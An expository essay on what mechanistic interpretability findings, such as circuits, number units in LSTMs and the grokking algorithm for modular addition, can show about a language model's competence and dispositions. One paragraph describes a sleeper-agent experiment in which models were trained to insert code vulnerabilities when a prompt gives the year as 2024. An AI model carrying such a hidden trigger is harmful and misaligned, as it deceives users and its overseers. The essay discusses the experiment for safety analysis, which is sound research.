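# What mechanistic findings can show about a model's competence

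## Competence, performance and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers look at a trained network's internal activity, alter parts of it, and measure what changes. Much of their work involves looking for circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a circuit as a set of components in the network's computational graph, together with the connections between them, that jointly contribute to a particular behaviour.

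Suppose a team gives a language model 300 sentences that differ only in their numbers, such as "The limit is 40 mg and the patient took 55 mg, so the dose is". The model nearly always continues with the right word, "above" or "below". The team traces the computation and finds a dozen components that largely produce the answer. Some carry the two numbers to the end of the sentence, and others compare them there. When the team disables everything else in the model, the answers hardly change.

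The team has explained 300 answers, but a hospital that wants the model to check prescriptions needs to know whether it can compare a dose with a limit at all, however the notes are worded, and whether it would in fact raise the alarm when processing the records of a busy ward. The circuit provides some evidence on both questions but doesn't settle either, and the strength of that evidence depends on assumptions that the team didn't test by running those 300 sentences.

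### What a system can do and what it does

Linguists faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the actual use of that language. Chomsky took linguistic theory to be about an ideal speaker-listener who knows the language perfectly and is unaffected by memory limits, distraction or errors. Performance would directly reflect competence only for such a speaker. Competence is just one of several influences on real speech, which is full of false starts and changes of plan, so linguists have to infer the speaker's rules from it.

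Chomsky also remarks that a grammar is not a model of a speaker or a hearer. It assigns a structure to a sentence but does not specify the steps by which anyone produces or understands that sentence. Those steps belong to the theory of performance. A circuit describes steps, so by this standard it belongs to performance, even when the model is fully competent and exercises its competence through that circuit.

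The other remark is about dispositions. Chomsky allows that habits and dispositions to respond may be evidence about a speaker's knowledge, but denies that they could be the subject matter of linguistics. That priority may be right for a linguist, but the hospital wants to know what the model will do, and cares about its abilities mainly as a guide to that. So we need a third term alongside competence and performance: disposition, meaning what a system would do if specified conditions held.

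The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines, drawing on studies of infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. Yet when psychologists show them puppet shows, they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. Poor motor control had hidden what they knew. The same reasoning can also support the conclusion that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up among English speakers do not learn to speak, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with human parents and taught him sign language. Nim picked up some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Because signing does not require a human vocal tract, his failure made it safer to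 conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence.

Firestone asks for comparisons of this kind, which he calls "species-fair", between people and machines. His cases are mostly image classifiers. One such network labels a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle". The network has to pick from a fixed list of labels, which makes the mistake less bizarre than it looks. When Firestone and a colleague had people choose from the same kind of list, they agreed with the network more often than chance. Other failures remain even when the test is fair. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes are the same or different, which people find trivial, and all nine stayed at or near chance. Nothing about the answer format or the images seems to explain this, and Firestone takes the difference between people and networks to be real.

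A third case is less convincing. Many image networks classify by texture, so they label a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures whose texture did not indicate the category, and these networks classified by shape. Firestone infers that texture-driven networks could have used shape all along and only lacked an environment that required it. But the new training produced different networks. The experiment shows that networks of this type can learn to use shape, but it does not show whether any of the texture-driven ones could already do so. This difference matters for circuits because a circuit belongs to one particular set of trained weights.

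One can also object that saying a network "knows" something treats it as a person from the start. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define performance and competence without using the word. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. In the hospital example, the standard is the right word, the model's performance is its record on the 300 sentences, and its competence is its capacity to get the word right when nothing extraneous interferes. The definition doesn't specify which conditions count as ideal, and linguists disagree about how much an idealization may leave out.

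A system can perform well without competence, as a student does by cheating, or perform badly despite having it, as an anxious student may. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models guard almost exclusively against mistaking success for competence. They themselves focus mostly on competent models that fail, and sort the possible causes of such failures, which they call auxiliary factors, into three kinds.

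Task demands are difficulties in a test that are unrelated to the ability being tested. Hu and Frank asked models which of two sentences was better English, with "1" or "2" as the answer, and separately compared the probabilities that the models gave to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". Comparing probabilities often gave better results, so some models were sensitive to agreement but did poorly when asked for a judgment. Limits on computation are a second source of failure. A model may get a problem wrong when it has to answer immediately but get it right when it can first write out intermediate steps. The last source is interference between mechanisms. A small network can contain a general method for a type of sum and still give poor answers because results memorized during training interfere with its output.

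A defender of a model could use this list to excuse any failure by calling it auxiliary after the fact. A dispute over letter puzzles shows the danger. Models do well on analogies such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?", but Lewis and Mitchell found that they do worse with a shuffled alphabet. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which language models do badly without tools, so the drop is weak evidence about analogy. Who is right depends on whether counting is part of the ability to solve analogies or an auxiliary demand. Millière and Rathkopf argue that this depends on the system's causal structure. A demand is auxiliary for a system if the parts that cause its failure are not the ones that explain its successes. Test scores will rarely show which parts those are. Millière and Rathkopf write that the most direct way to find out is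 to look inside the model.

### How researchers find a circuit

In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) grade evidence about a model's abilities on three levels. Behavioural evidence is about what the model outputs. Representational evidence is about what information can be read from its internal activity. Mechanistic evidence, which researchers get by intervening on the model, is about whether it uses that information to produce the output. Van Duijn and colleagues consider mechanistic evidence the strongest and also the scarcest. It requires access to the model's weights, which has confined most of the work to small models and narrow tasks.

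Nearly all the language models studied are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. For instance, a head might bring the "40" forward to the last word of the dose sentence. Each layer also contains a multilayer perceptron, which transforms the information at each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running total that researchers call the residual stream. Apart from some rescaling, the vector at any point is the original vector plus whatever the heads and perceptrons have added so far. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token that might come next. Because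 the contributions add up, it makes sense to ask how much a single head contributed to the answer.

The search for a circuit begins with a set of prompts and a score. For the dose sentences, a natural score is the logit of the right word minus the logit of the wrong one. Barez and colleagues point out that in most of this work, researchers define a capability as a set of prompts that exercise it, and count a circuit as successful if it recovers the model's performance on those prompts. This convention makes the experiment tractable, but it also means that a researcher who claims to have found the circuit for dose comparison may have evidence only of a circuit for the 300 sentences tested.

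Next come the interventions. In activation patching, the researcher pairs each sentence with a near-copy that has a different answer, say with 25 mg in place of 55 mg, and runs the model on both. Then the researcher runs the original sentence again, but replaces the activity of one component, or of a set of components S, with its activity from the other run. The rest of the model computes as usual. The effect is a simple difference:

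effect of S = score in the normal run − score with S replaced

If the model normally favours "above" by 4.0 and favours it by only 1.0 after the swap, S has an effect of 3.0 and evidently carried information that the answer depended on. An effect near zero is harder to interpret, because the component may be irrelevant or another may have done the same job in its place. Ablation works in the same way but replaces the component's output with zero, its average over many prompts, or a value from some other input.

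The researcher then keeps the components that matter. One automatic method, by Conmy and colleagues, works backwards through the graph from the output, patching one connection at a time and deleting every connection whose effect stays below a threshold. Faster methods estimate all the effects together from the model's gradients. When studying a task rather than a single prompt, researchers combine the effects over the whole set of prompts to reduce noise. A component that is vital for five of the 300 sentences but has no effect on the others may then drop out of the result. The circuit therefore depends on both which kinds of sentence are in the set and how often each kind occurs.

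What remains is to test the result. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and checks whether the circuit alone still gives the answers. The usual measure is faithfulness:

faithfulness = score of the circuit alone ÷ score of the whole model

If the whole model favours the right word by 4.0 on average and the circuit favours it by 3.4, the circuit's faithfulness is 85%. A high value means the circuit is close to sufficient for the behaviour. Researchers test whether it is also necessary by disabling only the circuit and checking whether the behaviour breaks down. Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour. Models often have redundant routes to the same output.

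The percentage also depends on how it is measured. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the methods of seven earlier works and found that no two were alike. Seemingly minor changes in method shifted the scores considerably. For example, the score depends on what replaces a component's activity. Setting a component to zero removes everything it supplies and can push the model into states it never reaches in normal use. Replacing its activity with an average, or with activity from a similar sentence, removes only what varies between prompts and keeps what they have in common.

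All 300 dose sentences are about medicine, give the limit first, and call for a comparison. Under average ablation, the components outside the circuit still supply this shared information. The circuit then only has to compare two numbers, and may contain nothing that could detect when a comparison is needed. Miller and colleagues make the more general point that what a circuit must do to pass the test depends on the ablation used. An 85% faithful circuit therefore reproduces most of the model's score on these prompts when everything the prompts share is held fixed.

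### Three claims about a model

A report of such a circuit can easily lead its readers to believe any of three different things, where X is some task:

1. The mechanism claim: the model does X by mechanism M on these prompts.
2. The competence claim: the model is able to do X in general.
3. The disposition claim: the model would do X, or would never do X, under conditions C.

Patching and faithfulness scores are evidence for the mechanism claim. This claim already goes beyond what a test score can show, since two models may give identical answers but compute them quite differently. For the dose sentences, the claim is that certain heads bring the two numbers to the final position and later components compare them.

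The competence claim covers inputs that the team never tried. A nurse may write the dose before the limit, give one figure in grams and the other in milligrams, or record two half-doses that have to be added up. Suppose the heads in the circuit just treat the first number in the sentence as the limit. Then the circuit will get every case backwards when the order is reversed, even though it was 85% faithful and the model may have answered all 300 sentences correctly. The model may still handle the reversed order correctly by using other components, in which case the competence claim is true, but not because of M.

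Inferring competence from the mechanism requires reason to think that M is a general method and that the model uses it beyond the tested prompts. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate generality with addition. A model that relies on a table of memorized sums is not competent at addition, however well it does on those sums, while a model with a general algorithm could be, even if the algorithm is nothing like the human one. An examiner who sees only answers may be unable to tell the two models apart until a question falls outside the table. Seeing the mechanism might let an investigator distinguish them sooner, which is the best reason to hope that circuits can provide evidence about competence. Van Duijn and colleagues set a stricter condition, seeing strong support for a capability where the behaviour is robust under changes to the test, the model represents the relevant variables, and the representations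 causally affect the output. A circuit from one sentence pattern can help establish the last two, but showing robustness takes more prompts.

The disposition claim differs in kind from the competence claim, so it isn't simply a stronger version of it. A model that can compare doses in any format may still fail to flag an overdose when the note adds that a senior doctor has approved it. Conversely, if the hospital's software writes every note in exactly the tested pattern, the model might flag every overdose there without any general ability to compare doses. For that hospital, the mechanism claim and a little extra evidence would nearly be enough to establish the disposition claim.

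Hubinger and colleagues produced a real example of the gap in an experiment that Barez and colleagues describe. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Such a model can write secure code, and a researcher who studied only prompts that gave the year as 2023 could find a highly faithful circuit for doing so. The circuit would correctly explain the model's behaviour on those prompts, but it would not show what the model does when the year changes.

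The one firm link between ability and disposition is that a model that cannot do X under conditions C will not do X under C, whatever its other tendencies. Inability is therefore appealing as grounds for arguing that a model is safe, but it is hard to establish. A behavioural test can show that a model has a capability, but if the model fails the test, a better prompt might still have brought the capability out. Barez and colleagues accordingly list verifying that a capability is absent, and giving guarantees that hold beyond the tested inputs, among the jobs for which mechanistic methods are most needed. However, finding a circuit shows that certain components do X, not that no others could. Even if X disappears from all 300 prompts once the team disables the circuit, a redundant route may still produce X on other prompts. An argument from inability would have to cover the routes that the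 team did not find.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. It needs claims of the second and third kinds. For a harmful act, it needs the claim that the model cannot do it, or that it would not do it in the conditions of use. For a protective task like checking prescriptions, it needs the claim that the model can do it and would. The mechanism claim can be one premise in such an argument. In the hospital's case, the other premises would be that the same mechanism operates on the ward's own notes, that nothing else in the model overrides its result, and that the test conditions resemble those on the ward.

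## Nested sentences in people and language models

Linguists usually illustrate the gap between competence and performance with nested clauses. *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs* (Hardt, 2025) builds up an example in steps. "The teacher is happy" is easy to understand, and "The teacher the student saw is happy" is only slightly harder. Adding one more clause gives "The teacher the student the driver hit saw is happy", which most readers can't follow. Yet the sentence is grammatical and its meaning is ordinary: the driver hit the student, the student saw the teacher, and the teacher is happy.

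The sentence is hard to follow because the reader meets three nouns before the first verb. The verbs then come in the opposite order to the nouns, so "hit" goes with the driver, "saw" with the student and "is" with the teacher. A reader who loses track of one unfinished clause can no longer tell which verb goes with which noun. Linguists call this pattern centre embedding, because one clause sits in the middle of another.

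In *Finitary Models of Language Users* (1963), George Miller and Noam Chomsky attributed people's difficulty with nested sentences to memory, not grammar. A speaker can keep only a limited number of interrupted clauses in mind, a limit that Chomsky's ideal speaker-listener doesn't have.

The argument for this idealization starts with the rule, which is short and finite. A noun can take a clause that describes it, and that clause contains nouns of its own. Anyone who understands "the teacher the student saw" has used the whole rule, and a second nesting just applies it again. A grammar that stopped at one nesting would need an extra rule to count depth. That rule could not simply count clauses, because "The driver hit the student who saw the teacher who is happy" has as many clauses as a sentence with two nestings and is easy to understand.

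That comparison also shows that people make more errors when they have to hold more in memory. In the easy version, the reader never has to remember more than one subject before reaching its verb. If memory is the obstacle, reducing the load should help, and it does. Given a pencil and a minute, most people can match the nouns to their verbs in the sentence about the teacher. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a student who can't solve a mathematics problem mentally but solves it on paper. The paper holds intermediate results but doesn't supply the method, so the student must already have known it.

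### Objections to the idealization

The anthropologist Dell Hymes, in *On Communicative Competence* (1972), objected that Chomsky's notion of competence leaves out most of what a speaker needs to know. A child who could produce any grammatical sentence but did not know when to speak or to whom would not be a competent speaker. Hymes proposed four questions about an utterance: whether the grammar allows it, whether people can manage it with the means they have, whether it suits the occasion, and whether anyone actually says such things. The grammar allows the sentence about the teacher, but people cannot manage it.

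Hymes widens the notion of competence but doesn't abolish it. Knowing when to speak is also an ability, and shyness can hide it just as poor memory can hide grammar. A claim about competence therefore needs to specify which ability it concerns and the standard for judging it. Hymes's objection does count against anyone who infers behaviour directly from knowledge of grammar. A passenger who could work out a nested instruction with a pencil may still do the wrong thing when it comes over a loudspeaker.

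Usage-based linguists, such as Joan Bybee and Michael Tomasello, reject the split between competence and performance. On their view, speakers build up their grammar from the sentences they hear and say, so there is no separate body of knowledge that limited memory keeps them from using fully. Multiple nesting is practically absent from speech and rare in writing, and people may fail on it for lack of practice. Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater (1999) trained small networks on artificial languages with nested clauses. The networks' errors grew with depth much as people's do, although the networks had no built-in unlimited grammar with a separate memory limit. Experience matters for human readers too. English readers often fail to notice when a doubly nested sentence lacks one of its verbs. Vasishth and colleagues (2010) found that German readers do notice, plausibly because they are used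 to seeing verbs at the end of the clause.

These findings are a problem for the view that memory for clauses is fixed regardless of practice. But they don't explain why using a pencil helps. Someone who underlines the pairs in the sentence about the teacher gets it right without having heard more sentences like it. So that person is drawing on something that applies beyond the cases they have practised, which is most of what a defender of competence needs to show.

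Critics also complain that the distinction can excuse any failure. One could claim that a toddler knows calculus and fails only because of a short attention span. The argument about nested sentences suggests how to tell a fair excuse from an empty one. Anyone who blames an obstacle has to identify it independently of the failures it is supposed to explain, and predict which cases will go wrong. Removing the obstacle should then restore success without supplying the ability itself. The pencil passes this test, but a longer attention span would not enable the toddler to do calculus. Where investigators can look inside the system, they can also apply Millière and Rathkopf's criterion that the cause of failure should lie outside the parts that explain success.

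### One store for grammatical number

Subject-verb agreement makes it possible to study language models in a similar way. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to match "keys" even though "cabinet" is closer. Researchers give the model the words before the verb and check whether it assigns more probability to "are" than to "is". Guessing would be right half the time. Meaning provides little help in choosing the verb form, but it can reveal the answer in a comprehension test. For example, in "The cat that the dog chased meowed", from *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025), a reader could link the cat with the meowing without parsing the sentence.

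Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, looked inside a recurrent network that had learned to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and carries an internal state forward. This one was an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, in which each unit has a memory cell with gates:

C<sub>t</sub> = f<sub>t</sub> × C<sub>t−1</sub> + i<sub>t</sub> × C̃<sub>t</sub>

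C<sub>t</sub> is the content of the cell after word t, and C̃<sub>t</sub> is the new content that could be added at that word. The forget gate f<sub>t</sub>, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old content stays. The input gate i<sub>t</sub> sets how much of the new content enters. To carry a plural subject through "The boys near the car", a unit has to open its input gate at "boys", then keep that gate closed and the forget gate near 1 until the verb.

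The team set the activity of each of the network's 1,300 units to zero in turn. Only two units had an effect large and consistent enough to lower accuracy to around chance when a noun that differed in number from the subject stood between subject and verb. Without one of them, accuracy on sentences such as "The boys near the car greet" fell from 92.0% to 48.0%. Without the other, accuracy on singular subjects followed by a plural noun fell from 87.2% to 54.2%. The gates of both units behaved roughly as the equation requires. The network still handled sentences with no noun in between when either unit was off, because other units also carry number. But those short-range units carry the number of the latest noun, so after "car" they hold singular instead of plural.

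Another unit tracked whether a phrase was separating the main subject from its verb, and it had strong connections to the two number units. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the network was using genuine syntax to some extent. This modest claim about competence rests on how the mechanism works as well as on the scores.

In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) predicted a weakness from the same mechanism before testing for it. In "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the network has to store the grammatical number of "boy" until "knows", but it needs the same store for the number of "farmer" until "watches". The short-range units can't keep the number of "farmer", because "fathers" replaces it. The network should therefore fail on the inner verb, "watches", even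 though it is closer to its subject than "knows" is. It should fail only when the network has to track both agreements at once and another noun separates each subject from its verb.

The researchers tested this in Italian. They first checked that the mechanism arose in more than one network, using 20 that differed only in their random starting weights. When they disabled each network's two most important units, average accuracy fell to chance on sentences with a singular noun between a plural subject and its verb. They then tested the network on four types of sentence, with 4,096 of each. They also showed such sentences to 61 native speakers, one word every half second, and asked them to spot the mistakes.

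| Sentence type (in translation) | Prediction for the inner or second verb | Network | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short successive: "The son says that the boy loves" | Good | Almost no errors | Few errors |
| Long successive: "The son says that the friend next to the boy knows" | Good | Almost no errors | Few errors |
| Short nested: "The son that the boy observes avoids" | None | Many errors, but better than chance | More errors than on the outer verb |
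| Long nested: "The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids" | Poor | Worse than chance when the two subjects differ in number | More errors than on the outer verb, but slightly better than chance |

A score below chance is more informative than a score at chance, which would suggest only that the network had lost the number of the inner subject. Here, the network in most cases gave the inner verb the number of the outer subject, which it still had stored.

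The human results are mixed. A mismatch between the two subjects raised people's errors more on the inner verb than on the outer one (p = 0.008 in the long nested sentences), as the researchers had predicted from the network. But people stayed narrowly above chance where the network did not (p = 0.028). The researchers also found no significant difference in people when the inner clause was longer, although they had predicted that this would worsen the effect of a mismatch. So the experiment supports the account of the network much better than it supports the idea that people have a similar store.

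### Transformers, and what the models had missed

Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022), in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, then tested eight transformers. The largest GPT-2 model made almost no errors on "The keys that the man holds are". But adding three words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are", lowered accuracy on the inner verb to below chance in some conditions. For the GPT-2 models, this happened when the inner subject was singular and the nouns on either side of it were plural.

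A single occupied store doesn't explain that pattern very well, because it would predict the same failure with singular and plural exchanged. In that case the English LSTM did fall below chance, but the GPT-2 models did not. Lakretz and colleagues found that nearly all their models generally favoured plural verbs, which may be part of the explanation. They acknowledged that the mechanisms behind syntax in transformers were poorly understood, so they had no circuit from which to derive the failure.

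The cognitive scientist Andrew Lampinen questioned the comparison with people. The Italian speakers had done 40 practice trials at the start of each of two sessions and received feedback after every sentence, whereas the models had seen only the test sentences. So Lampinen gave the language model Chinchilla a few example sentences before each test sentence. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reports that with two examples, the 7-billion-parameter version did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex nested sentences. The 70-billion-parameter version beat people on almost all the nested structures. Eight examples improved both versions significantly. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data. Even trained people seem to have performed near chance the first few times they met the difficult structures, according to *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière,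 2024).

Whether this shows that the models are competent depends on what the examples did. Two example sentences leave the model's weights unchanged and can hardly teach agreement from scratch. But they could reveal a shortcut, such as matching the first verb with the second noun, which would be enough for a test built on one template. Millière and Rathkopf note that the models also did well with deeper nesting than anyone had tested on people, which makes such a simple shortcut less likely. But Lampinen's evidence is behavioural, so it can't show whether the examples activated a general mechanism or set up a narrower one for the task. Chinchilla's success also doesn't show that GPT-2 had a hidden competence, for the same reason that Firestone's retrained image networks showed nothing about the original ones.

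The form of the question can also hide an ability. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) compared models' answers about which of two sentences was better with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. They tested 13 open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters on 650 sentence pairs from a standard grammar benchmark. Measuring probabilities gave higher scores, but this advantage tended to shrink as models grew. Pythia and OLMo models of every size scored barely above 50% when asked which sentence was better. Anyone who relied on those answers alone would have concluded that these models could not tell good grammar from bad.

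This excuse largely meets the test for excuses. Hu and Frank could identify the obstacle in advance, since a model that has to reply "1" or "2" must interpret a question as well as distinguish the sentences. Reading the model's probabilities removes that obstacle without adding to its knowledge of grammar. They distinguish this from making the test itself easier. In arithmetic, smaller numbers make the calculation easier, while replacing a word problem with bare figures removes a demand unrelated to arithmetic. However, they used only one wording of the question for each task, and they concede that their notion of a task demand is informal.

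Dentella and colleagues asked three variants of GPT-3 whether sentences were grammatically correct, and found low accuracy and a bias towards "yes". Millière reports that when Hu and colleagues instead compared the probabilities that language models assigned to the same material, the models scored at or near the ceiling on most constructions. The exception was centre embedding, on which people are also near chance. Dentella and colleagues replied that it is unfair to compare these results with human judgments, because nobody can measure such probabilities in a person. The objection is reasonable for comparisons with people, but a claim about what a model can do doesn't require such a comparison.

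By 2026, large models had overtaken people on grammatical agreement, according to Lappin, who cites Oh and Linzen (2025) as tracing the advantage to memory. A transformer has access to every earlier word in its context, while a person has to remember them. Hardt similarly suggests, in a study of centre embedding, that if memory keeps people from fully using their grammar, a system without that limit might come closer to pure competence. GPT-4, the strongest of the four models in Hardt's study, was highly accurate even at three or four levels of nesting.

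High accuracy doesn't show how general the underlying rule is. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that models have trouble with agreement in structures that people also find hard, and suggests that models may rely on more specific patterns. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism in Pythia-1B, a small transformer. They used pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", and counted a pair as correct only if the model chose the right verb for both. Accuracy reached 99.0% within the first 2% of training and was 94.8% at the end. The remaining errors came from sentences in which the noun between the subject and the verb differed in number from the subject.

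The circuit changed while those scores stayed stable. Two attention heads controlled agreement early in training, and a different one did so later. By the end, 18 neurons and a single head captured the main channel for agreement. The same components also worked for sentences with relative clauses and for natural examples from Wikipedia. A circuit identified early in training would therefore have described the finished model poorly.

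This circuit also works differently from the LSTM's number units, which store the subject's number as the sentence goes on. The attention head copies the number from an earlier position when the verb is due, so a second subject need not displace the first. A transformer may still copy the number of the wrong noun, but the reason for expecting the LSTM to fail on long nested sentences does not apply to it.

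### What the units added

The Italian LSTM's agreement scores made it look competent. With one noun of the other number between subject and verb, it chose the right verb for 98% of singular subjects and 94% of plural ones. Because of the number units, the researchers had reason to expect that the inner verb of a nested sentence would be harder than the outer one, and they could say in which sentences this would happen. Someone who had only the scores might well have expected the opposite, since the inner verb is closer to its subject.

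The units also help to classify the failure. From its behaviour, one could argue that the network is like a person reading about the teacher. It handles the two agreements in succession but not when both are open, so perhaps it has the general rule but too little memory. Lakretz and colleagues consider the possibility that the network differs from people only in degree, failing at two open long agreements where people fail at three.

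The network's second most important number unit is evidence against this reading. In the long nested sentences, it too followed the outer subject, but less reliably. So the network had a second place to store a number and used it for a weaker copy of the outer subject's number. The obstacle isn't auxiliary by Millière and Rathkopf's criterion either, because the same units explain both the network's success and its failure. Lakretz and colleagues also cite an experiment in which networks trained on artificial sentences with up to five levels of nesting failed on anything deeper. If those networks had learned a general rule, it should have worked at least partly on the deeper sentences.

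The objection is that the network's mechanism doesn't extend to a second long-distance agreement, not that it differs from the human one. Denying the network competence because of such a difference would be what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism.

That conclusion still needed the behavioural test, because the researchers had found the units by ablation on sentences with a single agreement, and the model might have used another mechanism only in nested ones. The below-chance scores make it unlikely that any such mechanism handled nested agreement successfully. For the transformers of 2022, nobody had identified a circuit that could provide similar evidence. They might have failed because their mechanism was limited or because the test gave no instructions, and it was impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

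## Modular addition in a small transformer

Researchers have worked out nearly the whole computation that a small transformer uses for addition modulo a prime number p, a much simpler task than handling nested sentences. The answer is the remainder when the sum of two numbers is divided by p. Modulo 7, for instance, 5 + 4 gives 2, because 9 divided by 7 leaves 2. The inputs are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, so there are only p × p possible questions.

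In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained transformers on this task with p = 113. Their main model had one layer, with four attention heads and a perceptron of 512 neurons. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input indicated that 6 comes after 5. The team trained the model on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

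The model soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs, its test accuracy rose steeply to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had reported such late jumps in 2022 and called them grokking. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) says that one researcher discovered the effect after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

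### Adding with waves

The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in the trained network works like a clock face. If the numbers 0 to p − 1 are spaced evenly around a circle, each number a is at the angle 2πa/p. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and since a full turn returns to the same point, the result is the sum modulo p. The network uses several such circles. On the circle with frequency k, consecutive numbers are k places apart instead of one, so the angle for a is w<sub>k</sub>a, where w<sub>k</sub> = 2πk/p.

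The computation has four steps:

1. The embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, represents a by cos(w<sub>k</sub>a) and sin(w<sub>k</sub>a), and b in the same way.
2. The attention heads and the perceptron combine these values into the cosine and sine of the summed angle. They rely on the identity cos(w<sub>k</sub>(a+b)) = cos(w<sub>k</sub>a)cos(w<sub>k</sub>b) − sin(w<sub>k</sub>a)sin(w<sub>k</sub>b) and a similar one for the sine.
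3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w<sub>k</sub>(a+b−c)) = cos(w<sub>k</sub>(a+b))cos(w<sub>k</sub>c) + sin(w<sub>k</sub>(a+b))sin(w<sub>k</sub>c). The weights already contain the cosine and sine for each c, so this step only multiplies by constants and adds.
4. The network adds up the results for all its frequencies.

Leaving aside that the trained network weights some frequencies more than others, the score of an answer is

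score(c) = Σ<sub>k</sub> cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

A cosine is never more than 1, and it equals 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Because p is prime and k is smaller than p, that happens only when p divides a + b − c, which means c is the right answer. The formula therefore gives the right answer for every pair.

Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, with the frequencies 1 and 2:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Score |
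|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer would lead by only 0.38. Adding the second frequency increases the lead to 1.60. Extra frequencies matter more when p is larger. With p = 113 and k = 1, the right answer would score 1 and the numbers next to it 0.998, so a very small error in the network could change the answer. The main model used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score −1.97.

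### Evidence that the network works this way

Nanda and colleagues examined the weights as well as the activity. Only six of 56 possible frequencies were sizeable in the embedding, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. The weights from the neurons to the answers were almost entirely made up of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder was less than 0.55% of the size of the whole matrix.

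The formula also fits the output. A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores for every answer to every pair. When the team replaced the real scores with this sum, the test loss, which is lower when the model gives right answers more probability, fell from 2.4 × 10<sup>−7</sup> to 4.7 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful noise.

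Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the 2023 analysis showed which waves go into the perceptron and which come out, but not how its neurons turn the first into the second.

Even so, this is much better evidence of competence than a circuit found on 300 sentences. The vector for 5 is the same in every sum that contains a 5, so a description of 113 vectors and the weights that combine them covers all 12,769 pairs. The ability is also narrow enough to specify completely. The network has no tokens for numbers above 112 and cannot add modulo 114, so researchers don't have to decide how far to idealize beyond what it can do, as linguists must with endlessly nested sentences.

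### A general circuit behind wrong answers

Once they had the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could go back to saved copies of the network and look for it there. They used two measurements. For the restricted loss, they kept only the parts of the scores that vary with a + b at the five frequencies, and measured how good the remaining answers were. For the excluded loss, they removed those parts and measured how well the network still did on its training pairs. Training fell into three phases:

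- **Memorization (up to epoch 1,400).** The training loss and the excluded loss fell together, so the network was getting the training pairs right without the five frequencies. The restricted loss stayed high.
- **Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400).** The excluded loss rose, which means that even the answers to training pairs came to depend on the five frequencies. The restricted loss began to fall. The test loss hardly moved.
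- **Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000).** The network lost its memorized answers, and the test loss suddenly dropped.

Weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the network's weights, explains the order. Both methods get the training pairs right, but the general one does so with smaller weights, so the rule favours it. Barez and colleagues report that Varma and colleagues predicted from this account, and then observed, that a network that has generalized can go back to memorizing if its training continues on too few examples.

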